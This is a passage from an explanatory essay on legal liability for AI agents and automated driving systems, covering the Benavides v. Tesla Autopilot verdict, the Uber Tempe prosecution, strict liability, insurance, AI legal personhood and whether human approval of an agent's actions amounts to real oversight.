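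In the United States, state law governs most product liability claims, and courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced that September, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The most informative American case so far concerns a car, because a car is clearly a product.

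### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

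McGee was a human on the loop, and he accepted that he had known it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, and didn't sound a warning about them or brake. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got Autopilot back by stopping, putting the car into park and then into drive again. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual restricted automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it on this road.

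In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

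Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, argues against holding a maker liable for a supervisor's recklessness. The plaintiffs had argued that the car needed three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused collisions by reacting to hazards that weren't there. They warn that companies will leave out safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

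The argument about braking is reasonable, especially because McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The other two features were rare but feasible, as Cadillac had been selling a system with both since 2017. Tesla also had unusually good evidence that McGee wasn't supervising the car.

Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. If the verdict stands, a customer's promise to supervise will not fully protect a maker that can see the customer isn't supervising.

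### The prosecution in Tempe

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, recklessness or gross carelessness. Someone who tells an agent to steal is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. Cases are harder when someone meant no harm but didn't supervise the agent closely enough.

Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver in a self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had turned off the car's automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on the operator to intervene. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, states that the car detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez, and questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in that situation.

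Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Because of the plea, no jury weighed the driver's inattention against Uber's decision about the brakes.

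Uber did settle with Herzberg's family, but the two cases show how much liability depends on whether a case is civil or criminal. A civil jury can assign a third of the responsibility to the maker. A prosecutor has to decide separately whether each defendant committed a crime, and it is much easier to prove what one person in a driver's seat was doing than to prove a guilty state of mind in a company where many people shaped the design. A reviewer who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position to the driver if the result is serious enough for a prosecution.

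### Strict liability, insurance and legal personhood

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which brings strict liability under American law. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

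Strict liability affects how much people use an agent, as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose that, even after every sensible precaution, each order the agent places carries €1 of expected harm to patients. The manager could place the order without causing harm, but using the agent saves the practice 50 cents. Under negligence law, a careful practice keeps the 50 cents and the patients bear the €1. Under strict liability, the practice has to pay the €1 too, so it would lose 50 cents on each order and gives the job back to the manager.

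If only developers were strictly liable, the practice would have less reason to keep its own list of allergies. Such a rule could also discourage developers from offering useful agents whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them. Making both developers and deployers liable, but only for physical injury, would partly meet that objection. This rule would resemble the EU directive, except that the patient wouldn't have to prove a defect.

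Compulsory *insurance*, as for cars, would make sure somebody could pay. Insurers could also charge less to a practice whose reviewer catches planted errors, which would give the practice a direct reason to test him. But insurers have few past losses from which to calculate premiums, and the losses may not be independent, because a faulty update could make the agents at a thousand practices buy latex on the same morning. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so the owner should check whether her existing policy covers the agent.

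*Legal personhood* for AI has had some official support. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in a 2018 open letter, and the Commission never proposed it. The simplest argument in favour is that victims would have an identifiable defendant with its own funds. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), add that advanced AI systems able to hold property and make contracts would have something to lose from conflict with people.

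The main danger of making an agent a legal person is that its owners would use this to avoid liability, as with the agent-run company that had €100 in the bank. Requiring the agent to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance would reduce that danger, but lawmakers could require the same of the owner without creating a new legal person. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems that have their own goals to protect, so it offers little reason to make a purchasing agent a legal person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws may not be enough, because the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law already allows software to control a company with no human members.

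### Real oversight or somebody to blame?

A token approval does little to protect the practice against the patient's claim. The manager is an employee, so the practice is liable for his carelessness, and he probably couldn't pay her anyway. The approval is more useful to the company that sells the agent. The EU directive stops that company from using its terms to limit what it owes an injured patient, but it doesn't cover the practice's own €900 loss, and the terms may well determine who pays for that. Sellers therefore have a reason to add approval buttons that customers will click without reading, especially where the likely losses are financial.

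How courts divide damages also affects whether makers invest in safety. Tesla's $42.6 million share was a third of about $129 million in compensatory damages. Suppose an extra safety feature would cost $60 million and prevent $129 million of harm. A maker that expects to pay only a third of the damages would leave it out, while one that expects to pay all of them would add it. Punitive damages changed that calculation in Tesla's case, but companies can't predict them reliably. The EU's rule that a third party's fault doesn't reduce the maker's liability gives makers a more dependable incentive, unless they can easily recover the money from the careless user.

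Liability can also discourage a company from finding out whether its oversight works. If the owner plants twenty wrong orders as a test and the manager catches three, a patient's lawyer can use the result to show that the owner knew the safeguard was weak. Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts became evidence against it in the same way. An owner who never tests creates no such evidence. Courts could remove this advantage by treating the lack of a test as evidence of carelessness, at least where a test is cheap and the possible harm serious. They could also credit an owner who tests, finds a weakness and promptly tightens the agent's limits.

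Lawsuits are also slow. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla was still appealing the verdict. The federal road-safety regulator acted sooner. After its investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention, some twenty months before the verdict. Other losses, like the C$650.88 in Moffatt, are too small for most people to pursue, so a company may find it cheaper to pay an occasional claim than to test its chatbot.

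Criminal law creates the worst incentive if prosecutors look only at the last person who could have intervened, because a company can then employ someone to take the blame as its "moral crumple zone". Prosecutors would do better to start with who decided what the reviewer could see and how long they had. The owner can prepare for civil claims by keeping a record of what appeared on the manager's screen and by negotiating, before she signs the contract for the agent, who pays when he approves a mistake he could not have spotted.
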